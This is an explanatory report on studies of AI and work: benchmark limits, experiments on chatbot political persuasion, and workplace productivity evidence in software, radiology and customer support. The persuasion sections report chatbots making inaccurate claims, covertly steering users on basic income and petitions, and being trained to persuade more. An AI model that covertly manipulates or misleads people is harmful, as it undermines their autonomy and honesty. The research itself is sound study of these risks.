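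Small changes in set-up can shift a score by several points. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its documents by viewing them as images, its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Brand and Burnham suspect that the original APEX-Agents set-up also held models back, because it gave them 79 tools, many of which duplicated software the models could already use. A low score may therefore reflect an awkward set-up, while an employer who used the same model without special preparation might get worse results than a carefully prepared test.

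Developers also choose tasks that are difficult for current AI. The professionals who wrote tasks for APEX-Agents could try them on the leading models and revise them. This partly explains the low scores at launch, which do not show how AI would have done on an ordinary day's work. For *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) picked fields where they expect the best models to be worth the most, such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading. The best model scored 12%. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) criticises GDPval for choosing fields by their share of GDP, since many tasks are not worth the price of the best models. That is a good reason to use different tasks for tracking the most advanced AI, but a test of displacement has to include ordinary work.

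Scores on public tasks can be too high if models were trained on those tasks or close imitations. Mercor wrote new tasks to extend BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure information online. Sonnet 5.5 scored 86.6% on the original and 73% on the extended version, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 85.8% and 48.2%. Even if the new tasks are harder, that would not explain why two models with nearly equal scores on the original ended up 25 points apart on the extended version. All 480 tasks in the original APEX-Agents are public, whereas 230 of the Remote Labor Index's 240 projects are private.

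### Occupations that no test covers

Tests of this kind cover only a small part of the economy. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 tests to the 18,797 tasks in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, and found that the tests covered 924 tasks, or about 5%. Only 208 of 923 occupations had a task with at least five test questions. Coverage is better for work that is easy to test on a computer. Of the 36 computing and mathematical occupations, 29 had such a task, compared with only 12 of the 89 healthcare practitioner occupations.

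Where tests are missing, exposure indices rely on judgement. People or a language model rate each task from its written description. This takes little enough effort to cover nearly every occupation, and economists can then compare the scores with employment and pay. An index of gaps, such as the OECD's Capability Gap Index of 2026, can in principle also show how far AI falls short, which distinguishes jobs that AI can nearly do from those it is far from being able to do.

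Indices are most useful alongside tests, because each measures something the other leaves out. In the rising-tide study, AI succeeded at fewer than half of text-based legal tasks but more than 70% of text-based tasks in installation, maintenance and repair. This does not put repair workers at greater risk than lawyers, because text is a small part of their job. Suppose an index showed that text-based tasks make up 20% of a repair worker's tasks and 80% of a lawyer's, and tests showed that AI succeeds at 70% and 45% of them, respectively. AI could then do about 14% of the repair worker's tasks and 36% of the lawyer's.

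An index on its own can overstate or understate what AI can do. Raters may consider a task within reach because AI can produce something that looks right, or out of reach because they last used a much older model. A yes-or-no rating also doesn't show whether AI succeeds 30% or 99% of the time. At 30%, AI might be useful if a person checks its work, while at 99% an employer might be able to drop the check.

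### Supervised use or replacement

GDPval is mainly evidence about supervised use, because it measured how long a professional takes to review the AI's work. If only wins count as success, GPT-5.2 Pro succeeds on 60% of tasks, far above the break-even rate of 24%. With the review costs from the original study, the average task would cost about $230, compared with $361 for a professional working alone. This saving assumes that reviewers recognise bad work and that someone has already written a clear brief.

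The Remote Labor Index is closer to a test of replacement, because the client would have to accept the work as it stands. Clients inspect a freelancer's work anyway, so the added cost of trying AI first is mostly the cost of running it. If Fable 5 used its full $150 budget on an average project, it would have to succeed about 24% of the time to break even, but its actual success rate is 15.8%. If it used $50, about 8% would be enough. Trying AI first could therefore already save money on some expensive projects, even though it fails on most. On a $200 project, however, a $150 attempt would need to succeed 75% of the time.

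None of these scores is close to high enough for an employer to stop checking work where errors are costly. In the earlier example, where an undetected error cost $10,000, removing the checker saved money only if the AI failed less than about 0.6% of the time. Most of the tests are too small to demonstrate such reliability, even with a perfect score. At 95% confidence, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.2% after 240 successes in a row, or 5% a day after 56 perfect workdays. If days were independent, an agent with Fable 5.2's actual success rate on ORGWorld would get through a five-day week without a failed day only about 16% of the time.

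Average scores can hide tasks that AI already does dependably. Vidgen and colleagues ran every APEX-Agents task eight times. Gemini 3 Flash passed 13.4% of tasks all eight times and failed 63.3% all eight times. If it had had the same 24% chance of passing each task, it would have passed almost none all eight times and failed only 11% all eight times. Because many failures recur, retrying helps much less than Demirer and colleagues' model of repeated attempts implies. But an employer who could identify the dependable tasks in advance could hand them over to AI while the average score was still low.

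Hong and colleagues at Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from their October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. They now partly automate that step in their daily work. As they remove tasks that AI has mastered, the average score on the remaining tasks can stay well below 100% even while people at Epoch do less of the work themselves.

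## Experiments on AI persuasion

In randomised experiments, talking to a chatbot for about ten minutes typically moves people's views on a policy by around 10 points on a 100-point scale. Views of famous candidates move less, and more than half of the change usually fades within a month. By 2026, chatbots could persuade people more effectively than campaign advertisements or the best human persuaders researchers recruited, at least in typed conversations with paid participants.

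### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments so far, with 19 language models and 707 political issues. The researchers collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 UK adults. Early versions of the paper counted each response as a separate participant. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a chatbot that tried to change their mind. The conversations averaged nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

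A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion by about 9 points, compared with 6.1 points for a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

Model size mattered less than many people had feared. Each tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model added about 1.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues give 10.6 points as typical of the leading models, and at that rate, doubling it would take almost seven tenfold increases. Among models that companies had prepared for release, size made no reliable difference. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training were 3.5 points apart.

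Hackenburg and colleagues then trained models to persuade. Having a model imitate 9,000 successful conversations did not help. They also added a second model that predicted, at each turn, which of a dozen or more possible replies would change the person's mind most. This raised the persuasive effect of open-source models by 2.3 points, from a base of 7.3. The effect of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o. Post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, but the average gain was 0.6 points for models that companies had already trained heavily.

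A model as small as Llama 3.1 8B can run on a laptop, so safeguards on the leading companies' chatbots would not stop a group willing to train its own model.

Instructions also affected persuasiveness. A prompt to fill the conversation with facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be persuasive, a gain of 27%. The bare instruction did better than prompts based on two techniques that have worked for human persuaders: reframing the issue around the listener's moral values, and deep canvassing, in which a canvasser draws people out about their own experiences.

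### Facts, true and false

Chatbots that made more claims tended to be more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation and found that each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between the chatbot versions they tested.

When models made more claims, a larger share of them were false. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings were close to those of professionals, judged 81% of all claims accurate. For the newer version of GPT-4o, the accurate share was 62% when the prompt asked for facts and 78% when it did not. This version was more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

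Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. A chatbot with this combination would make about 22 claims per conversation, of which six or seven (30%) would be inaccurate. The average chatbot in the experiments made between five and six claims, of which about one (16%) was inaccurate.

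The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, and probably add little persuasive power. A large model told to use fabricated information made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The most persuasive combination also made about three times as many accurate claims as the average chatbot. If each claim adds 0.3 points, removing all the false ones would reduce this combination's effect by only about 2 of its 16 points. This estimate is rough, because something else may explain why conversations with more claims are more persuasive. Still, it suggests that a rule against false statements would make persuasive AI more honest without making it much less persuasive.

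### Presidential candidates and a ballot measure

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had chatbots argue for one of two candidates in three national elections. In a fourth experiment, chatbots argued for or against a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise some psychedelic drugs. The effects below are in points on a 0–100 scale.

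| Contest | People | Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| US president, 2024 | 2,306 | Pro-Harris chatbot and pro-Trump chatbot | 2.9 |
| Canadian federal election, 2025 | 1,530 | Pro-Carney chatbot and pro-Poilievre chatbot | 10.0 |
| Polish president, 2025 | 2,118 | Pro-Trzaskowski chatbot and pro-Nawrocki chatbot | 9.9 |
| Ballot measure, people without strong views | 193 | "Yes" chatbot and "no" chatbot | 22.7 |
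| Ballot measure, strong opponents | 99 | "Yes" chatbot and control group | 14.8 |
| Ballot measure, strong supporters | 209 | "No" chatbot and control group | 5.6 |

Each figure for candidates is the gap between two groups that chatbots pushed in opposite directions, so a single chatbot produced only part of it. In Poland, the chatbot for Karol Nawrocki raised people's preference for him by 5.2 points. Waldron (2026), in the Cornell University release *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, describes the Canadian and Polish results as a shift of about 10 points among opposition voters. According to the paper's supplement, the 10 points are the gap between the two chatbots' audiences, which included people who already supported the candidate their chatbot promoted.

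In the US, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Donald Trump. According to Waldron, the shift towards Harris was about four times the effect of advertisements that researchers tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. People who already supported the chatbot's candidate also became about 2 points more likely to say they would vote.

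The effects in Canada and Poland were more than three times as large as in the US, and the topic of conversation explains a little of the difference. In Canada and Poland, the main version of the chatbot discussed the policy issue that the participant cared about most, while some of the US conversations were about the candidates' personalities. The supplement's estimates imply a US gap of about 2 points for conversations about personality and nearly 4 for those about policy, which is still far below the roughly 10 points in Canada and Poland. The choice of model does not seem to be the reason, since three models from different developers did about equally well in Canada.

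The most likely explanation is that Americans had already made up their minds. A referee who reviewed *Persuading Voters Using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), an earlier draft of the paper, pointed out that presidential nominees are among the best-known figures in politics and that Trump in particular inspires strong opinions. Consistent with this, a statistical model based mainly on people's preference before the conversation explained 94% of the variation in their preference afterwards in the US, compared with about 79% in Canada and Poland. The same reasoning would explain why people without strong views shifted a lot on the ballot measure.

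Here too, the chatbots were less persuasive when the researchers told them to avoid facts and evidence. The gap fell from 10 points to about 4 in Canada and 2 in Poland. In all three countries, the chatbots for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those for left-leaning ones, although the researchers had told both to be truthful.

Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that about a third of the US effect remained after a month. Lin and colleagues estimated this by recontacting participants and measuring how much of each person's initial change remained. They did not rely on a direct comparison of the two groups at one month because it could easily have missed an effect that had shrunk to about 1 point.

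### Does it help to know the listener?

Many warnings about AI persuasion concern personalisation, in which a chatbot uses information about someone, such as their age, politics and worries, to choose the argument most likely to persuade them. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, such information added only 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5 points, and none of the three personalisation methods tested added more than 1 point. In Poland, Lin and colleagues found no significant difference between personalised and non-personalised chatbots, though their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a difference of several points.

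In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic personal details about its opponent, the odds that the opponent moved towards its side were 81% higher than in debates between two people. Without those details, the difference between GPT-4 and human debaters was not statistically significant. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports that people were willing to give about $2 more out of $100 to a politician whose AI-written message suited their ideology.

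Differences in format may explain some of the disagreement. In an open conversation, people tell the chatbot what bothers them about an issue, and it can respond to that without having information about them beforehand. A persuader who writes a single message, or argues in a debate with fixed stages, learns less from the listener and so gains more from having that information. None of these experiments gave the model years of a user's private conversations, which a popular assistant might have.

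### Against advertisements

In the tuition experiment that Chen and colleagues published in 2025, a chatbot was about as persuasive as a campaign advertisement. A follow-up, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), found that newer models were more persuasive than an advertisement. It tested seven models on 19,145 people in two experiments. On in-state tuition for undocumented immigrants, conversations with four of the models raised support by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video advertisement, which each of the four outperformed.

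The evidence on the other issue, the federal minimum wage, is weaker. The advertisement appeared as a blank page because of a technical fault, so the researchers used a result from their earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the participants. This gave 5.9 points for the advertisement and 13.6 for the chatbots. The second experiment, which tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4, did not include an advertisement.

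The chatbots also had more time to persuade people than the advertisements, which lasted 30 to 60 seconds. The typical chatbot wrote more than 600 words over seven turns.

These effects look larger than those of Hackenburg and colleagues partly because they measure a different outcome, the share of people who support a policy at all. Someone who moves from neutral to mild agreement therefore counts in full. Velez and colleagues found that one open conversation with a chatbot about universal basic income moved people by 0.49 on a five-point scale, or about 12 points out of 100. The same conversations shifted the share of people who supported a specific payment by 21 percentage points.

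Some models were more persuasive than others, and their ranking was much the same on both issues. On the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved people by 16.7 points, GPT-5 by 14.5, Gemini 3 by 13.6 and Grok 4 by 10.7. A test of one company's model is therefore a poor guide to the risk from another's.

Chen and colleagues also cast doubt on the idea that facts drive persuasion. They used the same information prompt as Hackenburg and colleagues and found no overall gain in persuasion. The prompt made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. In their analysis of the conversations, persuasion had no clear relationship with the use of sources and numbers, but it had a strong one with suggesting an action, such as calling a state representative. This may be because GPT-5 suggested action mostly to people it had already won over.

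The two sets of results are compatible if facts help only up to a point. A chatbot barred from using facts does badly, as in Canada and Poland, but a model that already uses plenty may gain nothing from adding more. Telling a model to concentrate on evidence could also crowd out other things it does well.

### One message or a conversation

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither messages tailored to the reader nor interactive exchanges designed to make people think the issue through were clearly more persuasive than one generic message. This seems to contradict Hackenburg and colleagues, who found that conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a static message.

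The results conflict less than they appear to. The advantage of conversation was about 3 to 3.6 points, and an experiment needs many participants to distinguish a difference that small from chance. Argyle and colleagues also used earlier models. Both studies found that tailoring added little or nothing. A campaign may still do better with a message that works two-thirds as well as a conversation, because people can read it in a minute and need not reply.

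Conversation has a clearer advantage when people have their own reasons for a belief. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked believers in conspiracy theories to explain their evidence to GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. Velez and colleagues cite an average reduction of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials of this kind. The effect of their own open conversation about basic income was somewhat smaller, at 0.36.

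Waldron reports that the arguments also worked when people believed they were talking to a human expert, so trust in AI does not explain these results. Other experiments have used AI to do the reverse, persuading people to adopt conspiracy beliefs.

### Is AI persuasion superhuman?

In October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. Whether he was right depends on which humans the AI is compared with and under what conditions.

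The easiest comparison is with ordinary people, whom early AI systems only matched in persuasiveness. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with people who were paid bonuses for steering strangers' answers in an online quiz. Claude succeeded about 8 percentage points more often. However, the human persuaders were paid online survey-takers, most of whom have no particular talent for persuasion.

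For their 2026 contest, Hackenburg and colleagues looked for skilled persuaders. They first ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 online workers and kept roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far opinion shifted compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

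| Persuader | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 to 14 |

Even the best of the 275 individual persuaders had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI. Debaters also had two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at key moments in their own past conversations. Afterwards they made about 50% more claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1 point, which was not statistically significant.

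When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the coached debaters' writing speed and reply length, it lost its advantage and did exactly as well as they did. The debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, whereas the AI produced 294 words almost at once. Its advantage therefore came from how much it could write, and its individual sentences were apparently no more convincing than an expert's. The result does not show that facts alone made the difference, because a shorter reply also has less room for examples and reassurance.

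An employer or a campaign would have no reason to slow the AI down, so its speed is an advantage wherever people type. A spoken contest could be much closer, because at an ordinary pace of 150 words a minute, a debater could say almost 240 words in the time it took to type 54. However, AI can also speak, and listeners cannot skim.

Altman's prediction has come true if "superhuman" means better than expert humans at changing a stranger's mind in a typed conversation. These experiments did not test the harder standard of beating the best human in any medium, such as a canvasser on the doorstep, a trusted friend or a politician at a rally. Most people who had opposed a position did not come to support it after talking to AI, but 48% did, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human persuader.

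It is harder to judge whether persuasion came "well before" other abilities, because leading models also matched or beat professionals on most GDPval tasks by the time of this contest.

### Petitions and donations

Some experiments have measured what people do, since moving a slider on a survey takes almost no effort. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) used real UK petitions. Chatbots tried to get people to sign without revealing that purpose, so the experiment was partly about manipulation. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one comparison and 19.7 in another.

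The effects on attitudes did not predict the effects on signing. Researchers who measure only opinions may therefore identify the wrong methods as dangerous. Someone may sign because they already agreed and the chatbot gave them a reason to act. The conversations with likely US voters also suggest this.

In the final study of the 2026 contest, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children. The canvassers had to type, which is not how they usually work, so the result does not show that AI would outperform them on the street.

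Merely discussing a donation with AI may have little effect on how much people give. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some talked it over with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. Neither kind of advice changed the amount. With only about 150 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The result probably also differs from the fundraising study's because the advisers were helping people think rather than trying to raise money.

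### Why simulated voters are weaker evidence

Researchers can also have one language model try to persuade another that plays the part of a voter. This costs little and puts nobody at risk of manipulation. But the second model's stated agreement is not a change in belief that could later affect a vote, and real people may lose interest and leave the conversation, which the model does not do.

The result can also depend on which model simulates the voter. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models real political messages that used persuasion techniques. With neutral instructions, the models generally declined to endorse the messages, though some endorsed them more readily than others. The same persuader would therefore look weaker when tested on the more reluctant models than on the others, and neither result would be strong evidence of how well it persuades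 voters.

Simulations would be more useful if their answers reliably matched those of real people. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) checks this in a sensible way, by repeating an experiment on human beliefs with language models and giving each model exactly what a particular participant saw. Even a good match would need checking again for new topics and new persuaders. A simulation that reproduces how people react to existing arguments could still fail to predict how they would react to a more persuasive model's arguments, which is what a safety test needs to predict.

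### When nobody assigns the topic

Most of these experiments paid people to discuss a subject that the researchers had chosen. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, however, a chatbot covertly argued about universal basic income, and could do so only when the conversation allowed it. This shifted users' views by 0.034 standard deviations. At the end, some of the people who had used a normal chatbot had one conversation that was openly about the subject, which shifted their views by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

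The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade users about basic income. After five weeks, the topic had come up in conversations with only a third of them. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the platform, but basic income still never came up with 40% of users.

Lack of opportunity explains only part of the gap. If the chatbot had no effect on the people with whom it never raised the subject, its effect on the rest was about 0.06 standard deviations, a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. Much of the remaining gap is probably because the chatbot argued mildly. When the researchers paid users to discuss social media with a chatbot that had similar instructions, opinion moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and 60% of that effect remained three weeks later.

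The effect of the open conversation also looks larger because the researchers measured it within minutes. If 40% of it lasted a month, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' first study, the remaining effect would be about four times the covert effect.

Immediate measurement may also capture changes that some participants reported because they thought the researchers expected them. Participants in the experiments on voters knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). The petition and donation results suggest that such reporting does not fully explain the effects. Knowing about the attempt can also make people wary. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning before the conversation gave some protection. Experiments that announce the AI's purpose may therefore underestimate how much the same conversation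 would persuade people who were not told.

The participants may not be typical voters either. In Canada, people who trusted AI more changed their views more, and in Poland older people changed theirs less. Online survey panels may include too many people who trust AI and too few older people, in which case the measured effects are larger than they would be across the whole electorate.

Finally, participants in these experiments usually heard no reply to the persuader. In Canada, chatbots arguing opposite sides left their audiences 10 points apart, but each person talked to only one. A voter who talked to both might have ended up close to where they started. A follow-up after one month also cannot show how much of the effect would remain after a year of news, advertisements and arguments with friends.

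## Studies inside workplaces

Workers usually produce more when they use AI, but much of the gain can be lost before it reaches customers. The effect on staffing differs between occupations. Most of the detailed evidence comes from software, where firms adopted AI early and keep dated records of every change to their code.

### A firm that ordered a doubling

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) merged into the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

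AI may not account for all of that increase. When He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and adjusted for changes that affected everyone in the same month, output rose about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase came in early 2026 for all developers at once. Some of it may also be due to AI, which had begun reviewing everyone's code, so the true effect lies between 1.5 and 2.09 times.

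Developers submitted about 12% more pull requests when they started using AI, and most of the gain came later, as they used it more. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output within nine months, while light users gained nothing. Some of the heaviest users may have used AI more because they had more work to give it.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers with a numerical target did not meet it by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The share of changes that developers later undid did not rise. This is good evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but code can become harder to maintain without anyone undoing it.

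The extra work fell on code reviewers. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company turned to automated review, and the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share on which a reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%. Human review has declined elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations. By June 2026, reviewers there wrote 64% fewer comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes than they had on changes in early 2024, and 54% fewer on other changes.

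There is no sign that this company needed fewer developers. If total output tripled while output per person doubled, the number of people contributing code must have grown by about half. Some of them were probably existing managers who had gone back to coding. The company was an unusually favourable place for AI, with no limit on spending and many new projects. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022. The 12% rise in older repositories was not statistically significant.

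### From written code to released software

A merged change must still be released before customers can use it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured output at several later stages for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. The table shows their estimates for users of autocomplete, of agents that work alongside the developer, and of agents that work alone.

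| Stage | Output with AI, as a multiple of output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. This is compatible with the doubling at He and colleagues' company, because pull requests rose by a similar amount in both studies. He and colleagues did not measure what happened after code was merged, and most of the remaining loss in the table comes after the pull request.

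Demirer and colleagues attribute the loss to the human work that follows coding, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and this later work, so more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In the CES function described earlier, if the two are weighted equally, unlimited code would raise output by only 26% unless people did more of the later work. A firm in this position gains little from a better coding model. It can move developers from coding to reviewing, automate the review, or produce the same software with fewer people.

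Counting releases probably understates the gain, because many teams release on a fixed schedule and can put more into each release. Figures from four app marketplaces still suggest that the problem is real. New apps have become more common since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them. The figures exclude software that firms write for their own use.

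Companies that develop AI show a similar gap between code and results. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. In a July 2026 post summarised in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies a more than twofold gain for individual researchers. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a later METR assessment estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check these findings well.

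### Developers who won't work without AI

A randomised trial is the best way to separate AI's effect from the habits of the people who choose to use it. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Each company gave a random subset of its developers an early autocomplete tool. Among the 4,867 developers, those using the tool completed 26% more tasks, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

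A smaller trial by METR in early 2025 had the opposite result. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers did 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. They mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in the code editor Cursor, so the slowdown is out of date, but their misjudgement is still a reason to distrust surveys. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers a year later, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

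METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the original trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks for which AI was most useful.

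A pilot in November 2026 avoided this problem by giving everyone AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes how researchers randomly assigned participants to use either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up a model-training script. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

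This speed-up is the gain from a newer model over an older one, so the gain over working without AI could be much larger. But the task was narrow and easy to time. He and colleagues found no clear extra gain for AI users over non-users after any of three new models came out, though their estimates were imprecise. A better model may speed up a well-defined task long before it changes a whole company's output.

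Studies also disagree about which workers benefit most from AI. The answer would affect whom a firm keeps. Cui and colleagues found larger gains among less experienced developers. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study of about 160,000 programmers in which beginners used AI most but experienced programmers got the productivity gains. A study by He and colleagues found no significant difference between ranks of engineer. Productivity studies therefore offer no firm basis for predicting whether junior or senior staff would lose their jobs.

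### Radiology after Hinton's prediction

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton compared radiologists to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but not yet looked down. He advised people to stop training radiologists because he thought it obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

The technology did spread. According to Chicago Booth Review, the American College of Radiology lists more than 500 AI imaging products that the US regulator has cleared, including tools that find possible tumours, flag urgent scans and help draft reports. But the college describes the shortage of radiologists as a "crisis", and some hospitals and imaging centres have had backlogs of more than a month. One cause is an ageing population that needs more scans.

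The best evidence on how AI affects radiologists' workload comes from a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast cancer screening with or without AI. In ordinary screening, two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, a specialist image-reading system sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and marked suspicious areas for them. Interim results in 2023 showed a 44% cut in reading workload, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

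The cut could not have exceeded 50%, because a radiologist still read every scan. A 44% cut implies that only about one scan in eight went to two readers. To cut more than 50%, a hospital would have to let AI clear some scans alone, which the trial did not test. Jessie Gommers, first author on the full results, said the findings do not support replacing health professionals with AI.

The saving did not reduce accuracy. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report that screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it. False alarms were about equally common in both groups. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% rarer in the AI group, but chance could easily explain that difference.

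Cutting the work of reading mammograms by 44% saves a lot of labour, but it need not eliminate any radiologists' jobs. Radiologists also read other scans and do work besides reading. Where patients wait weeks for a scan, a hospital can use the time saved to shorten the queue. The effect could be different in a country with enough radiologists and steady demand.

Despite the shortage, AI may have affected employment, since hospitals might have needed even more radiologists without it. Hinton's predictions were more accurate about the technology than about jobs. If medical schools and hospitals had taken his advice, the shortage would now be worse.

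### Customer support

Customer support is a clearer case of replacement. In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that an AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer-service chats in its first month, which it said was equivalent to the work of 700 full-time agents. The company had also largely stopped hiring, and its own staff fell from about 5,500 at the end of 2022 to about 3,400 at the end of 2024, mostly through attrition. Klarna credited AI with part of this reduction, but it was also under pressure to cut costs.

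In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that too much attention to cost had lowered the quality of service. The company began recruiting human agents again so that customers could always reach a person, but its AI assistant continued to handle most chats.

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice system that answered calls. The bank workers' union objected that calls were increasing and that managers were having to answer phones. In August the bank reversed all the cuts, apologised, admitted that the jobs were still needed and offered to let the workers stay.

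Support work is easier to hand over to AI than radiology because many questions are short and routine, a mistake about a refund rarely does lasting harm, and no rule requires a qualified person to check each answer. Patients in a queue will also use every extra scan a hospital can offer, but few customers will contact their bank more often because answering them costs less. Productivity gains are therefore more likely to reduce staffing in support than in radiology. The reversals show that firms can misjudge how well AI must perform, particularly when they count the calls it answers and overlook the customers who have to call back.

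Announcements of this kind are weaker evidence than the software studies, because companies that want to impress investors have a reason to credit AI with cuts they would have made anyway, and little reason to announce it if they later rehire.

### The jobs these studies miss

A firm that adopts AI can add staff while its industry loses jobs. Suppose a firm with 100 workers doubles its output per worker and takes enough customers from its rivals to increase its sales by 150%. It now needs 125 workers. If the rivals lose the same amount of business and cut staff in proportion, 150 of their workers lose their jobs. Researchers studying only the first firm would record a 25% increase in employment, although the industry had lost 125 jobs.

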